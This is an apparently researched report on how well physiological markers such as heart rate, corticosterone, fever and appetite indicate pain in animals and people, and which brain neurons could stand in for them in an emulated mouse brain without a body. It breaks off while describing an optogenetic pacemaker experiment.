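Patients under general anaesthesia are unconscious, but their hearts often beat faster when a surgeon cuts into them. According to *Protocol for modulating anesthesia delta oscillations using closed loop auditory stimulation*, unconsciousness prevents the experience of pain, but nociceptive signals still reach the thalamus and cortex. These signals can also activate the sympathetic nerves and raise heart rate and blood pressure.

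A small pilot study, *The nociception level index (NOL) response to intubation and incision*, recorded heart rate and the nociception level index in 16 patients having keyhole surgery on the chest. The index combines heart rate with other signals, such as the skin's electrical conductance. When anaesthetists passed a breathing tube into the windpipe, the index rose by 90 percent. Heart rate rose by an average of 9.4 beats per minute, or 12 percent, and remained significantly raised for 130 seconds.

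Half of the patients had an epidural, a fine tube that delivers painkilling drugs close to the spinal cord. After the first cut, the index rose by 13.9 points in patients without an epidural and by 5.4 points in those with one. All the patients were unconscious, so this difference is what one would expect if the index followed nociceptive signals in the cord. But each group had only eight patients, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely.

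The heart's response to surgery is also unreliable. *Evaluation of Nociception during Pediatric Surgery* reports that even the strongest electrical stimulation of a nerve may raise an anaesthetised child's heart rate by only 5 percent. *Intraoperative Assessment of Surgical Stress Response Using Nociception Monitor under General Anesthesia* points out that bleeding, a change of posture and drugs that act on the circulation can all change heart rate or blood pressure during an operation.

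Patients under general anaesthetic provide good evidence that bodily signs of pain can change without felt pain. Some doubt remains because an anaesthetic occasionally fails to keep a patient unconscious, and a patient might feel something and not remember it.

### Surgery on brain-dead organ donors

Felt pain can be ruled out with much more confidence in brain-dead organ donors. Their brains have permanently stopped working, but their hearts still beat while a ventilator supplies oxygen. If a surgeon's cut raises a donor's blood pressure, felt pain cannot be the cause.

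*Endocrine stress reaction to surgery in brain-dead organ donors* (Fitzgerald, Dechtyar and colleagues, 1996) describes 11 donors who received no painkillers or muscle relaxants during the operation. Doctors had confirmed brain death either with scans that showed no blood entering the brain or with six hours of recordings that showed no electrical activity. At the first cut, mean blood pressure rose from 103 to 114 mmHg, while heart rate rose only from 103 to 105 beats per minute. Cortisol did not respond in any donor. Forty-five minutes after the surgeons opened the breastbone, blood pressure had fallen to an average of 68 mmHg.

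Some donors respond much more strongly. Gramm, Zimmermann and Meinhold (1992), in *Hemodynamic responses to noxious stimuli in brain-dead organ donors*, measured adrenaline in two donors whose blood pressure surged. Adrenaline reached 4.7 times its starting level in one and 44 times in the other. The remaining 28 donors in the series showed no such response.

The largest of these studies, *Anesthetic Management of Brain-Dead Donors During Organ Retrieval* (Englbrecht, Piegeler and colleagues, 2026), examined the records of 85 donors at a German hospital and found no average rise in heart rate or blood pressure. Median heart rate was 94 beats per minute before the first cut, 93 during it and 95 afterwards. Four-fifths of the donors had received an opioid and two-fifths an inhaled anaesthetic. The opioid made no measurable difference. Donors given the anaesthetic sevoflurane had lower heart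 rates even before surgery, but their heart rates changed no more or less at the cut than those of other donors. Because the anaesthetists chose who received which drug, the drugs may still have hidden some responses. In an earlier study that Englbrecht and colleagues review, 14 donors had no anaesthetic, and their heart rate and blood pressure were higher six minutes after the cut.

Researchers attribute the responses to spinal cord reflexes, which can keep working after the brain has died. Signals from the wound reach the dorsal horn, where neurons excite the cord's sympathetic neurons. These narrow the blood vessels, speed up the heart and stimulate the adrenal medulla, the inner part of the adrenal gland, to release adrenaline. In the donors that Gramm and colleagues studied, adrenaline rose more than noradrenaline, which suggests that the adrenal medulla was involved.

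*Organ and tissue DBD*, a guide for anaesthetists from New Zealand's organ donation service (ODNZ), recommends a short-acting beta-blocker to control the surges in blood pressure that these reflexes cause. The guide also explains to operating staff that the drugs donors receive are not "an anaesthetic", since a brain-dead person cannot feel pain.

Cortisol comes from the outer part of the adrenal gland, and its release depends on the HPA axis. Brain death interrupts this axis at its start, because signals from the wound can no longer reach a working hypothalamus. The pituitary can survive, because some of its blood comes from arteries outside the brain's outer covering. In three of the 11 donors that Fitzgerald and colleagues studied, ACTH rose by 33 to 60 percent during surgery, but cortisol did not change.

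A cortisol response to surgery is better evidence of the brain's involvement than a rise in blood pressure is. But it is not evidence that the patient felt anything, because surgery can activate the HPA axis in an unconscious patient, as *Mathematical evaluation of responses to surgical stimuli under general anesthesia* explains.

### Lasting pain with normal corticosterone

Rats with an injured nerve are a well-studied example of probable pain without the expected hormonal response. In the usual procedure, called chronic constriction injury, a surgeon ties four loose threads around the sciatic nerve in one hind leg. Over the following days, that paw becomes so sensitive that the rat pulls it away from a light touch.

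*Sciatic nerve injury rebalances the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis in rats* (Sosa, Boorman and Keay, 2022) reports corticosterone levels in 15 rats before and after a sciatic nerve injury. The researchers drew blood at the same time every day through a tube in a neck vein, without using a needle. They also got the rats used to handling over three days, which reduced the risk of measuring stress caused by the sampling. After the injury, all the rats became more sensitive to touch and cold. Their corticosterone varied more from rat to rat, but it did not change significantly from its pre-injury level on any of the next six days.

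The injury can change the HPA axis without changing the level of corticosterone, so measuring only that hormone would miss the effect. ACTH rose sharply in the nine rats that behaved towards intruders much as they had before the injury. It tended to fall in the other six, which became persistently less dominant. In a separate set of rats, the less dominant animals had more ACTH receptors in their adrenal glands. Sosa and colleagues concluded that the axis had adjusted in different ways that led to the same level of corticosterone.

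Other experiments tested whether the axis had stopped working. Bomholt, Mikkelsen and Blackburn-Munro (2005), in *Normal hypothalamo-pituitary-adrenal axis function in a rat model of peripheral neuropathic pain*, restrained rats for 20 minutes. ACTH and corticosterone rose as much in rats with an injured nerve as in rats given a sham operation. The axis could therefore still respond to a new threat, even though it had stopped responding to the nerve injury or had never responded to it for long.

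Ulrich-Lai, Xie and colleagues also found normal hormone levels 13 to 23 days after the injury (*Limbic and HPA axis function in an animal model*, 2006). But the gene for CRH, the hormone that starts the HPA response, had become more active in the central amygdala, though not in the part of the hypothalamus that drives the pituitary. The injury had therefore changed a brain region involved in emotion without a detectable change in blood corticosterone.

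A withdrawal reflex alone does not prove felt pain, but the changes in social behaviour and the time that the less dominant rats spent grooming the injured leg make it more likely. Human patients provide more direct evidence. Sosa and colleagues cite a series of studies in which people with chronic pain had about the same resting cortisol as healthy people, and their cortisol still rose normally in response to a new source of stress or pain.

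Corticosterone is often, but not always, normal in lasting nerve pain. In *Neuropathic pain drives anxiety behavior in mice*, mice had raised corticosterone four to five weeks after a different nerve injury and spent less time in the lit part of a box, a sign of anxiety. *Differential neuropathic pain sensitivity and expression of spinal mediators* compared three strains of rat after chronic constriction injury. Corticosterone rose in all three in the first days. By the third week it had fallen below its starting level in Fischer rats (from 354 to 258 nanograms per millilitre) but was still above it in Lewis rats. Bomholt and colleagues contrast their results with models of inflammatory pain, in which the HPA axis changes profoundly.

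### A slow heartbeat in a person in pain

Beta-blockers weaken the link between pain and heart rate. Noradrenaline and adrenaline speed up the heart by binding to beta-receptors on its cells, and beta-blockers occupy those receptors. The sympathetic nerves can still fire after an injury, but the heart responds less. A patient on a beta-blocker can therefore have a normal pulse while clearly describing the pain of a broken wrist.

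The argument rests more on how beta-blockers work than on any one trial. It is complicated by the possibility that the drugs also relieve pain, in which case a slow pulse might partly reflect that relief. *Reliability of nociceptive monitors vs. standard practice during general anesthesia* cites conflicting studies of knee pain, one of which found no evidence that the drugs reduced it by a clinically meaningful amount. But *Pain in the body, harm to the heart* describes a randomised crossover trial of low-dose propranolol in women with chronic widespread pain and a jaw disorder, and concludes that this drug can relieve some kinds of chronic pain. Propranolol may do so by acting on the nervous system rather than through its effect on the heart.

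Pacemakers and heart transplants also alter the heart's response to harmful stimuli. Transplant surgeons have to cut the heart's nerves, so the new heart initially depends on adrenaline in the blood to speed up. A transplant patient's steady pulse therefore doesn't show that a complaint of pain is mistaken.

### Running and mating

Some of the same markers rise when an animal does something it seeks out. Rats choose to run long distances on a wheel and will press a bar to reach one. Leuner, Glasper and Gould (2010), in *Sexual Experience Promotes Adult Neurogenesis in the Hippocampus*, note that this running raises their stress hormones. In their own experiment, male rats that had mated for 30 minutes had higher levels of the stress hormone corticosterone than males left undisturbed. After 14 daily sessions with a receptive female, the difference had disappeared.

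Part of the initial rise may have come from the surroundings, because the mating rats were in a new cage and the undisturbed rats were in their home cages. But Buwalda, Scholte and colleagues compared mating with social defeat, in which a rat loses a fight to a stronger one, and found similar corticosterone responses (*The acute glucocorticoid stress response does not differentiate*). Mating also produces a rewarding state that depends on the brain's own opioids, according to *Mating-induced neurogenesis and cell proliferation in male rats depend on opioid signaling* (Bedos, Sánchez Núñez and colleagues, 2025), so it is hard to interpret corticosterone as a sign of suffering during mating.

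These cases suggest that a fast heartbeat or raised corticosterone is evidence of a body preparing for exertion or threat, and pain is one common reason for that preparation. How strongly either marker indicates pain therefore depends on how often it appears with pain and how often without it.

### What a positive or negative reading is worth

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a marker appears in 80 percent of animals in pain and 30 percent of animals not in pain, and that 20 percent of the animals in a laboratory are in pain. Out of 100 animals, 20 are in pain and 16 of these have the marker. Of the 80 that are not in pain, 24 have it too. So 40 animals have the marker and 16 of them are in pain:

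P(pain | marker) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

A positive reading doubles the probability of pain, but the animal is still more likely than not to be free of it. The other 60 animals do not have the marker, and four of them are in pain:

P(pain | no marker) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.60 ≈ 7%

A negative reading is evidence against pain only because the marker would probably have appeared if the animal had been in pain. A beta-blocker makes the marker less likely to appear, so a negative reading becomes weaker evidence. For example, the marker might normally appear in 80 percent of animals in pain and 30 percent of animals not in pain, and the drug might reduce those rates to 30 and 15 percent. If the probability of pain was 20 percent before the test, a negative reading would lower it to about 7 percent without the drug, but only to about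 17 percent with it.

An emulated mouse with no heart or adrenal gland is the limiting case. Its heart rate cannot rise if it is suffering, and cannot rise if it is not. Both rates are zero, so the absence of a rise is certain either way:

P(pain | no marker) = (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 20%

| Illustrative case | Marker appears if in pain | Marker appears if not in pain | Probability of pain after a positive reading | Probability of pain after a negative reading |
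|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living animal | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Living animal on a beta-blocker | 30% | 15% | 33% | 17% |
| Emulation without the organ | 0% | 0% | Cannot occur | 20% |

The starting figure of 20 percent is only for comparison. For a real emulation, it would have to reflect what the programmers had done to the animal and how likely it is that software can feel pain at all. Whatever the figure is, the absence of a heart doesn't change it. An observer who treated the emulation's lack of a heart rate like a living mouse's normal heart rate would lower the estimate from 20 percent to 7 percent and be wrongly reassured.

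### Whether such unspecific markers are worth missing

Running, mating and a spinal reflex can all produce the same readings as pain, and losing some of these markers would matter little. Corticosterone, for example, often returns to normal while a nerve injury continues to hurt, so an emulation of a rat with an old nerve injury would lose little by not having it.

But even if a marker often appears without pain, its absence can still be evidence against pain. If the marker in the example appeared in half of the animals not in pain, instead of 30 percent, a positive reading would raise the probability of pain only to 29 percent. A negative reading would still lower it to 9 percent, because the marker would miss few of the animals in pain. Heart rate after surgery may be useful in this way, though nobody has established how many animals in pain it misses.

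The markers can also reveal pain that an observer misses, as heart rate probably did after the sperm-duct operation. An emulation with a mechanical body might look well after such an operation, and observers would have none of these markers to prompt a closer look.

Muscle relaxants prevent a patient from moving during surgery, so anaesthetists have to rely more on heart rate and blood pressure, which remain among the most common guides to pain relief during operations. A fault in an emulation's simulated muscles could likewise suppress a grimace or a limp. A simulated heart that responded to the brain through separate nerves would offer a check, since the same fault might not affect it.

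An unspecific marker is often most useful alongside a better one. Suppose a grimace appears in 60 percent of mice in pain and 10 percent of mice that are not (these numbers are also invented). Seeing a grimace then raises the probability of pain from 20 to 60 percent. If the marker from the earlier example is also present, the probability rises to 80 percent, and if it is absent, the probability falls to 30 percent. In an emulation without the organ, the probability would stay at 60 percent, and a laboratory deciding whether to stop an experiment would have only the grimace as evidence.

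This calculation assumes that the grimace and the marker occur independently among mice in pain, and also among mice not in pain. In practice, other causes, such as fear or rough handling, can produce both, and the second reading then adds less evidence. *Machines, mathematics, and modules* notes that expectation and mood can also alter the body's response to a harmful stimulus. Measuring heart rate, skin conductance and blood pressure together would not make the readings independent, because the same burst of sympathetic activity can change all three.

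## Where each marker leaves the brain and what could be read instead

A brain-only emulation has no heart to speed up after an injury, but it still has the neurons that would have made the heart beat faster. A researcher could record all of them at every moment, which nobody can do in a living mouse. Their firing might stand in for heart rate if it changed when the emulated animal was hurt. To find the right neurons for each marker, a researcher would have to trace its pathway back from the organ to the point where the signal leaves the brain.

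### Heart rate

According to the review *Neurocardiology*, the brain regions that influence the heart include parts of the frontal cortex, the insula (a region of cortex that processes signals from the organs), the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the parabrachial complex. Even a single region can have opposing effects. In animals, stimulating parts of the amygdala's central and medial nuclei speeds up the heart, while stimulating the front of the amygdala slows it, according to *Post-stroke Arrhythmias*. The amygdala's total activity would therefore be a poor substitute for heart rate.

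The routes from these regions converge in the medulla. The main sympathetic relay there is the rostral ventrolateral medulla (RVLM), which receives direct input from the hypothalamus. *Brain Regulation of Cardiac Function during Hypoglycemia* explains that RVLM output can increase when other neurons excite it directly or when a neighbouring group that normally inhibits it becomes less active. RVLM neurons send axons to the sympathetic preganglionic neurons, whose axons leave the central nervous system. *The Heart–Brain Axis in the Artificial Intelligence Era* places the preganglionic neurons that control the heart in the upper chest segments of the spinal cord. A scan of the brain alone would miss them, so the last sympathetic signal in a brain-only emulation is the one sent to these neurons.

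One advantage of losing the spinal cord is that a reading from the medulla would exclude spinal reflexes. The cord's sympathetic neurons also respond to signals from a wound without input from the brain, which is why blood pressure can surge in a brain-dead donor. The reading would still include reflexes that run through the medulla itself, which can continue in an unconscious patient.

The vagal neurons that send signals to the heart lie inside the brain, and there are few of them. In *Molecularly defined circuits for cardiovascular and cardiopulmonary control*, Veerakumar, Yung and colleagues (2022) traced nerve fibres from the mouse heart back to the nucleus ambiguus, a small group of cells on each side of the medulla. They found about 35 neurons per side that slow the heart when blood pressure rises, and about 15 of a second type linked to both heart and lungs. A researcher could therefore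 read much of the vagal command from roughly 100 cells. Another part comes from the dorsal motor nucleus of the vagus. *Autonomic Neural Circuit and Intervention for Comorbidity Anxiety and Cardiovascular Disease* describes connections to both nuclei from the parabrachial complex, which carries nociceptive signals.

Activity in the nucleus ambiguus neurons that slow the heart is no more specific to distress than a slow heartbeat is. *Molecular Disambiguation of Heart Rate Control by the Nucleus Ambiguus* reports that stimulating one type of neuron there slows a mouse's heart, and that the same neurons become active when a mouse chooses to dive underwater.

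Recording both branches could still reveal changes that don't show up in the heart rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse's heart beats 500 times a minute at rest, each extra unit of sympathetic outflow adds 20 beats, and each extra unit of vagal outflow removes 20. If a fright raises both by five units, the heart rate stays at 500, but a recording from the medulla would show a large change.

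### Corticosterone

The HPA axis leaves the brain at the CRH neurons of the paraventricular nucleus, a small region of the hypothalamus. Neurons in the amygdala, hippocampus and cortex also make CRH, as *Single‐cell genomics meets systems neuroscience* points out, but those in the paraventricular nucleus are the ones that control the pituitary. The distinction matters for pain because, in the nerve-injured rats that Ulrich-Lai and colleagues studied, the CRH gene became more active in the amygdala but not in the part of the hypothalamus that drives the pituitary.

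Kim, Han and Iremonger (2019), in *Stress experience and hormone feedback tune distinct components of hypothalamic CRH neuron activity*, recorded these neurons in freely moving male mice. They gave the neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when a cell fires, and measured the light through an optical fibre. They reported this as ΔF/F, the change in brightness divided by baseline brightness, so a value of 0.5 means the neurons glowed 50 percent more brightly than at baseline.

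When the team played 64 mice white noise at 85 decibels for five minutes, the signal peaked at an average of 0.89 after 4.8 seconds. It averaged 0.39 over the five minutes and returned to baseline about four minutes after the noise stopped. In a group of eight mice, blood corticosterone rose from 34 nanograms per millilitre an hour before the noise to 148 nanograms per millilitre half an hour after it. The neurons responded within seconds to noise whose effect takes minutes to show in the blood. Reading them in an emulation would also avoid the handling that can distort a blood test.

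Six mice heard the noise once a day for four days. Their average response fell from 0.47 on the first day to 0.16 on the fourth. After a three-week break the response had recovered, and the team repeated the four days of noise. Across the eight sessions, the neurons' average activity correlated closely with corticosterone half an hour later (r = 0.90). This is the best evidence that the neurons' activity could replace the hormone as a marker, though it comes from only six mice. Much of the correlation probably arose because both measures fell as the noise became familiar, so it does not show how well the neurons' activity predicts the hormone in an individual mouse.

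The neurons also respond to painful events, but not only to those. Two brief electric shocks to the feet raised the signal by an average of 0.40 over five minutes, about as much as the noise did. In *Hypothalamic CRH neurons represent physiological memory of positive and negative experience*, Füzesi, Rasiah and colleagues (2023) found that activity rose when they put mice in an unfamiliar but harmless box and stayed high until the mice left. According to *Modulating reward and aversion*, activity also spikes when a mouse flees from a threat, then returns to normal once the mouse is safe.

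Unlike a fast heartbeat, which can accompany either pain or pleasure, CRH neurons can respond to good and bad events in opposite directions. Their activity fell when Füzesi and colleagues gave mice hazelnut spread, and it was still below its earlier level when the mice returned to the same box the next day. The neurons are still an unreliable gauge of how an animal feels. Mating probably activates them too, since it raises corticosterone. *A hypothalamic circuit for circadian regulation of corticosterone secretion* traces the pathway through which the body clock also excites them before a mouse's active period.

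Füzesi and colleagues also gave mice ten foot shocks in a box and put them back in it on each of the next three days. The mice froze less each time, but their CRH neurons and corticosterone responded just as strongly on the third day as on the first. The mice may still have been afraid without showing it, or they may have stopped being afraid while the hormonal response persisted as a habit. The recordings cannot settle which explanation is right, and the same doubt would apply to an emulated mouse that behaved calmly while its CRH neurons fired.

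### Temperature and fever

The preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, regulates body temperature. Its neurons signal the dorsomedial hypothalamus and the raphe pallidus in the medulla, which control how much heat the body produces and loses.

During an infection, immune signals cause the production of prostaglandin E2, which acts on the preoptic area. *Neural Mechanisms of Inflammation-Induced Fever* describes the prevailing explanation, in which preoptic neurons normally hold back heat-producing neurons in the medulla and fever begins when they stop. Consistent with this, *Prolonged activation of EP3 receptor-expressing preoptic neurons underlies torpor responses* identifies a single group of preoptic neurons that cools the body when stimulated and causes fever when inhibited.

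Osterhout, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *A Preoptic Neuronal Population Controls Fever and Appetite During Sickness*, found a nearby group of neurons with the opposite effect. They injected mice with lipopolysaccharide (LPS), a bacterial cell wall component that Lang and colleagues also used, and genetically labelled the neurons it activated. After the mice recovered, the researchers reactivated the labelled neurons with a drug that acted on an engineered receptor in those cells. Although the mice had no inflammation, their temperature rose, they sought out warmer surroundings and they ate less, but they moved around as much as usual.

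The team then destroyed the labelled neurons in other mice. LPS no longer gave these mice a fever or made them seek warmth, but it still reduced their eating and movement. The neurons are therefore necessary for the fever, but the loss of appetite must also have another source.

Adding up the activity of the whole preoptic area would combine neurons that warm the body with neurons that cool it, so a usable reading would have to separate the two groups.

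### Food intake and sickness

In the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, AgRP neurons promote eating and POMC neurons suppress it. Neurons in the parabrachial complex that release the peptide CGRP also suppress eating during illness and other threats. *Sex Differences in CGRP Regulation and Function in the Amygdala* describes the connection from these parabrachial neurons to CRH-producing neurons in the amygdala, which can modulate pain.

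Osterhout and colleagues traced connections from the fever neurons to the AgRP neurons. When they activated only these connections, the mice ate much less but kept a normal temperature. Activating the fever neurons' connections to temperature-regulating cells raised the mice's temperature without changing how much they ate. The same group of neurons can therefore change either marker without the other, depending on which connections are active, so someone reading only the firing of the whole group could not tell which marker would have changed.

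In *Brainstem ADCYAP1+ neurons control multiple aspects of sickness behaviour*, Ilanges, Shiao and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons that produce the whole pattern of sickness. They measured activity across the brain after an LPS injection and found an early, strong response in two neighbouring parts of the medulla: the nucleus of the solitary tract, where most of the vagus nerve's sensory fibres end, and the area postrema, where substances in the blood can easily reach neurons. Most of the excitatory neurons that responded there expressed the gene *ADCYAP1*.

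Switching on the neurons with this gene made healthy mice behave as if they were severely ill. Over 24 hours, the mice ate and drank 92 percent less and moved 90 percent less than after a control injection. Four hours after the drug, their core temperature was 28.4 °C instead of 36.6 °C. Mice given LPS while the neurons were inhibited ate an average of 1.35 grams in 12 hours, compared with 0.04 grams in mice whose neurons could still respond. Inhibition did not prevent the fall in temperature, so other neurons must contribute to it.

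LPS caused a fever in one laboratory and lowered body temperature in the other. Ilanges and colleagues, who saw the drop, used ten times the dose, which fits the tendency of severe inflammation to lower body temperature in mice.

These experiments show that activity in a few groups of neurons can produce much of an illness without any infection, so an emulated brain could in principle enter a state of sickness even though it has no immune system. It is less certain that the mice felt ill, because both teams measured only behaviour and bodily changes.

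But an emulated brain would probably not enter this state by itself after an injury. In a living mouse, immune signals activate the sickness neurons, and a brain-only emulation receives no such signals unless a programmer supplies them. Without them, inactive sickness neurons would show only that the input was missing. An observer also couldn't use these neurons to reconstruct the immune markers. When Ilanges and colleagues switched the *ADCYAP1* neurons on, the levels of three cytokines did not change. The inflammation begins in the tissues, so no command from the brain can be read in its place.

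The activity of AgRP neurons, which control hunger, is not a reliable substitute for measuring food intake either. Ilanges and colleagues activated these neurons in some mice, which would normally make them eat heavily, and then injected LPS. The mice lost their appetite almost as completely as other sick mice. Anyone looking only at their AgRP neurons would have expected them to be eating. If an emulation has a mechanical body, counting its eating movements would be simpler and probably more accurate.

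Body weight has no neural equivalent, because no neuron holds the running total of energy gained and spent. The brain responds to hormones that reflect the size of the body's energy stores, but those hormones come from outside the brain.

### The case for reading outflow directly

A programmer could try to restore heart rate as a marker by attaching a simulated heart to the emulated brain. There is a strong argument that this would add no evidence, because if the brain's outflow alone drives the heart, any information about the brain in the heart rate must already be in the outflow.

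Information theory has a precise version of this argument. Let B be the state of the brain, O the record of its outflow and H the record of the simulated heart rate. The mutual information I(B; O) measures how much an observer's uncertainty about B falls once the observer knows O. If B affects H only through O, then

I(B; H) ≤ I(B; O)

This result is called the data-processing inequality. The heart can lose information about the brain, as in the invented example where both branches rose and the rate stayed at 500, but it cannot add any.

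Living organs also add variation. *Regulation of ultradian pulsatility and stress responses in the human hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis* presents a mathematical model in which ACTH and cortisol rise and fall about every two and a half hours even when the brain's CRH signal is constant, because the pituitary and adrenal glands form their own feedback loop. The pituitary can also weaken a signal from the brain. When Kim and colleagues injected mice with corticosterone half an hour before the noise, ACTH reached 92 picograms per millilitre, compared with 179 in mice that weren't injected. The CRH neurons responded almost as strongly in both groups, so a hormone test would have suggested a much milder reaction than the neural activity did.

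The inequality holds only if O includes every brain output that affects the heart. A more detailed simulated heart might also respond to adrenaline or to the work of simulated muscles, and the brain's commands to release adrenaline and move those muscles would then count as outflow too.

Feedback creates a less obvious exception. If the simulated heart varies at random and sends signals back to the brain, its rate carries information about what the brain is receiving, even if the outflow never changes. An observer could recover this information by recording the brain's inputs as well as its outputs. Without random variation, the heart's starting state and the outflow completely determine its rate, so the problem does not arise.

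So an emulator loses no information by recording the outflow instead of simulating a heart. The inequality doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to interpret the outflow, though. Researchers have decades of experience with the heart rates of mice in pain but almost none with the firing of their RVLM neurons.

### Testing the neurons with painkillers

No one appears to have tested the neurons that drive the heart, the adrenal glands and appetite the way Arras and colleagues tested heart rate, with all four combinations of surgery and painkiller.

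The nearest equivalent is an experiment on CRH neurons. In *Propofol Alleviates Anxiety‐Like Behaviors Associated with Pain*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) injected an irritant into one hind paw of each mouse. The CRH neurons became more active, and the paw became more sensitive to touch. In brain slices from other mice, which had a nerve injury, CRH neurons fired more readily when stimulated.

Ten minutes after injecting the irritant, the team gave some mice propofol, a general anaesthetic. This reversed the rise in CRH activity. Four hours later, these mice had lower corticosterone than untreated mice and spent more time in the exposed parts of a maze, a sign of reduced anxiety, but their paws were just as sensitive to touch. Inhibiting the CRH neurons directly also made the mice seem less anxious without making their paws less sensitive.

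The mice may still have been in pain that their CRH neurons no longer reflected, or the treatment may have made the pain less unpleasant without changing nociception. The paw test measures only a withdrawal reflex, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, low activity in CRH neurons does not establish that an animal is free of pain.

Propofol is also a poor choice for validating this marker, because it acts on receptors in the CRH neurons themselves. The reading could fall even if the pain did not, just as a beta-blocker slows the pulse of a patient who is still in pain. A better test would make the same four-way comparison with a drug that works mainly at the wound, such as a local anaesthetic.

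### What a scan may not show

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. They would need a database of its parts and the rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. Reading the brain's outflow also requires knowing which neurons do what.

The parts list they describe includes the shape of each neuron and the location, size and type of each synapse. The teams that found the sickness neurons identified them mainly by their active genes. Even neighbouring cells can have different effects if they are of different types. When Ilanges and colleagues activated another group, found mainly in the area postrema, food intake fell by only 48 percent, and inhibiting that group did not restore the appetite of mice given LPS. Three further types in the nucleus of the solitary tract had no detectable effect on eating, movement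 or temperature. If a scan recorded shapes and synapses but not gene activity, a researcher would have to infer each cell's type from its position and connections.

CRH, AgRP and CGRP pose a more serious difficulty because they are peptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release alongside faster chemical messengers. Peptides can spread beyond the synapse and act for minutes, so a map of synapses does not show how much a neuron releases or which cells respond.

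Leaving out peptides could reverse the effect of a connection. *Opposing actions of co-released GABA and neurotensin* examines neurons that release both GABA, which inhibits other cells, and the peptide neurotensin. The two have opposite effects on preoptic neurons and on body temperature. An emulation that included only GABA might signal the body to warm up when the original brain would have signaled it to cool down, or the reverse. The heart's neurons may present a similar problem. *Neuromodulatory co-expression in cardiac vagal motor neurons* (Hornung, Robbins and colleagues, 2024) reports that vagal neurons connected to the rat heart have active genes for at least two peptides.

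This objection applies equally to a simulated organ. If missing peptides distort the outflow, a model heart will turn that outflow into a distorted heart rate. The rate might look plausible, which would make the error harder to notice.

### Outflow in a brain without feedback

Even a perfect model of the brain could produce unusual outflow if it received unusual input. For example, when blood pressure is normal, signals from the baroreceptors help to excite the neurons that inhibit the RVLM. If a programmer supplies no baroreceptor signal, this inhibition weakens, so sympathetic outflow should rise and vagal outflow should fall. An observer who compared the emulation with living mice might conclude that it was in constant distress, when its brain was responding to an apparent loss of blood pressure. Some distress could be real, though, if the missing signal affects how the emulation feels.

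Kim and colleagues tested what happens when one kind of feedback stays constant, which closely resembles clamped input. They gave mice metyrapone, a drug that prevents the adrenal glands from making corticosterone. After the noise, the hormone remained in the blood near its resting level, at 40 nanograms per millilitre, instead of rising to about 150.

The CRH neurons' immediate response to the noise was almost the same with metyrapone (averaging 0.38) as without it (0.36). But from about half an hour after the noise, activity settled at or below baseline in the untreated mice and at or above baseline in the mice on metyrapone. In an emulation with clamped corticosterone, these neurons' activity might therefore reflect a sudden shock fairly accurately but exaggerate how long its effects last. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with no corticosterone at all.

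Appetite neurons depend on the body too. *POMC neurons in heat* (Vicent, Mook and Carter, 2018) describes evidence that a slight rise in body temperature activates POMC neurons and reduces eating. Mice that lack leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, overeat, so an emulation without a leptin signal might appear hungry whatever else happened to it. Hunger and immune signals can also alter pain itself. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state* that a fast heartbeat changes activity in the insula and brainstem.

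An emulation offers a partial solution that no living animal can. A researcher could copy it, run both copies from the same starting state with the same bodily inputs, and simulate an injury in only one. Any difference in outflow beyond the model's random variation would come from the injury, even if the baseline was abnormal. The comparison would fail if missing feedback had already driven the neurons close to their maximum activity, because an injury could not raise it much further. It also would not show whether the change in outflow reflected felt pain.

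### The substitutes compared

Heart rate variability depends largely on rapid changes in vagal outflow. Many of these changes follow the rhythm of breathing, so an emulation without lungs or baroreceptors would not reproduce their normal pattern.

| Marker | What a brain-only emulation loses | What an observer could read instead | What validation the substitute needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | The rate itself, and any response that comes only from the spinal cord | RVLM neurons for sympathetic outflow; nucleus ambiguus and dorsal motor nucleus for vagal outflow | Recordings in living mice after surgery with and without painkillers; a new baseline for the baroreceptor input supplied |
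| Heart rate variability | The intervals between beats | Rapid changes in vagal outflow | Comparison with SDNN in living mice; tests of how missing signals from the lungs and baroreceptors change the pattern |
| Core temperature | Heat production and loss | Preoptic neurons that warm the body and those that cool it, recorded separately | Tests that separate injury from infection and room temperature; a check on peptides such as neurotensin |
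| Corticosterone | The hormone, including changes that begin in the pituitary or adrenal glands | CRH neurons of the paraventricular nucleus | A trial with a painkiller that does not act on these neurons; comparison at the same time of day; a new baseline for the hormone level supplied |
| Cytokines and acute-phase proteins | The release of these substances by tissues, immune cells and the liver | No equivalent in the outflow; sickness neurons can show a response to immune signals that a programmer supplies | Evidence that the supplied signals match the injury, and that the neurons' activity reflects how ill an animal feels |
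| Food intake | The food eaten and its effects on the gut and blood | AgRP, POMC and parabrachial CGRP neurons; eating movements if there is a mechanical body | Tests of whether the three groups together predict eating in injured and sick mice; realistic hormone and temperature inputs |
| Body weight | The balance of food, water and energy over days | Nothing in the brain | No neural reading to validate; a simulated weight would need a tested model of energy stores |

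## Experiments that change the heartbeat and watch the animal's behaviour

Recording from neurons instead of organs could recover some of the lost evidence, but the emulated brain would still receive no signal from a heart. To find out whether this missing signal matters to the animal, researchers need to change the heartbeat without directly affecting the brain. Most methods are not precise enough to do this. Caffeine speeds up the heart but also acts on neurons, and stimulating the vagus nerve changes breathing as well as heart rate.

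### A pacemaker controlled by light

Hsueh and colleagues used a more selective method. They injected mice with a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive channel, and only heart muscle cells produced the channel. Each mouse wore a fabric vest with a small light-emitting diode over its chest. A flash lasting a hundredth of a second passed through the skin, opened the channels and triggered a heartbeat. Control mice wore the same vest and received the same flashes, but their hearts lacked the light-sensitive channel.

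In the main experiments, the light drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second every two seconds, producing seven or eight very fast beats each time. The team chose short bursts to imitate the brief rhythm disturbances that can occur under stress, and to limit the fall in blood pressure that pacing causes.

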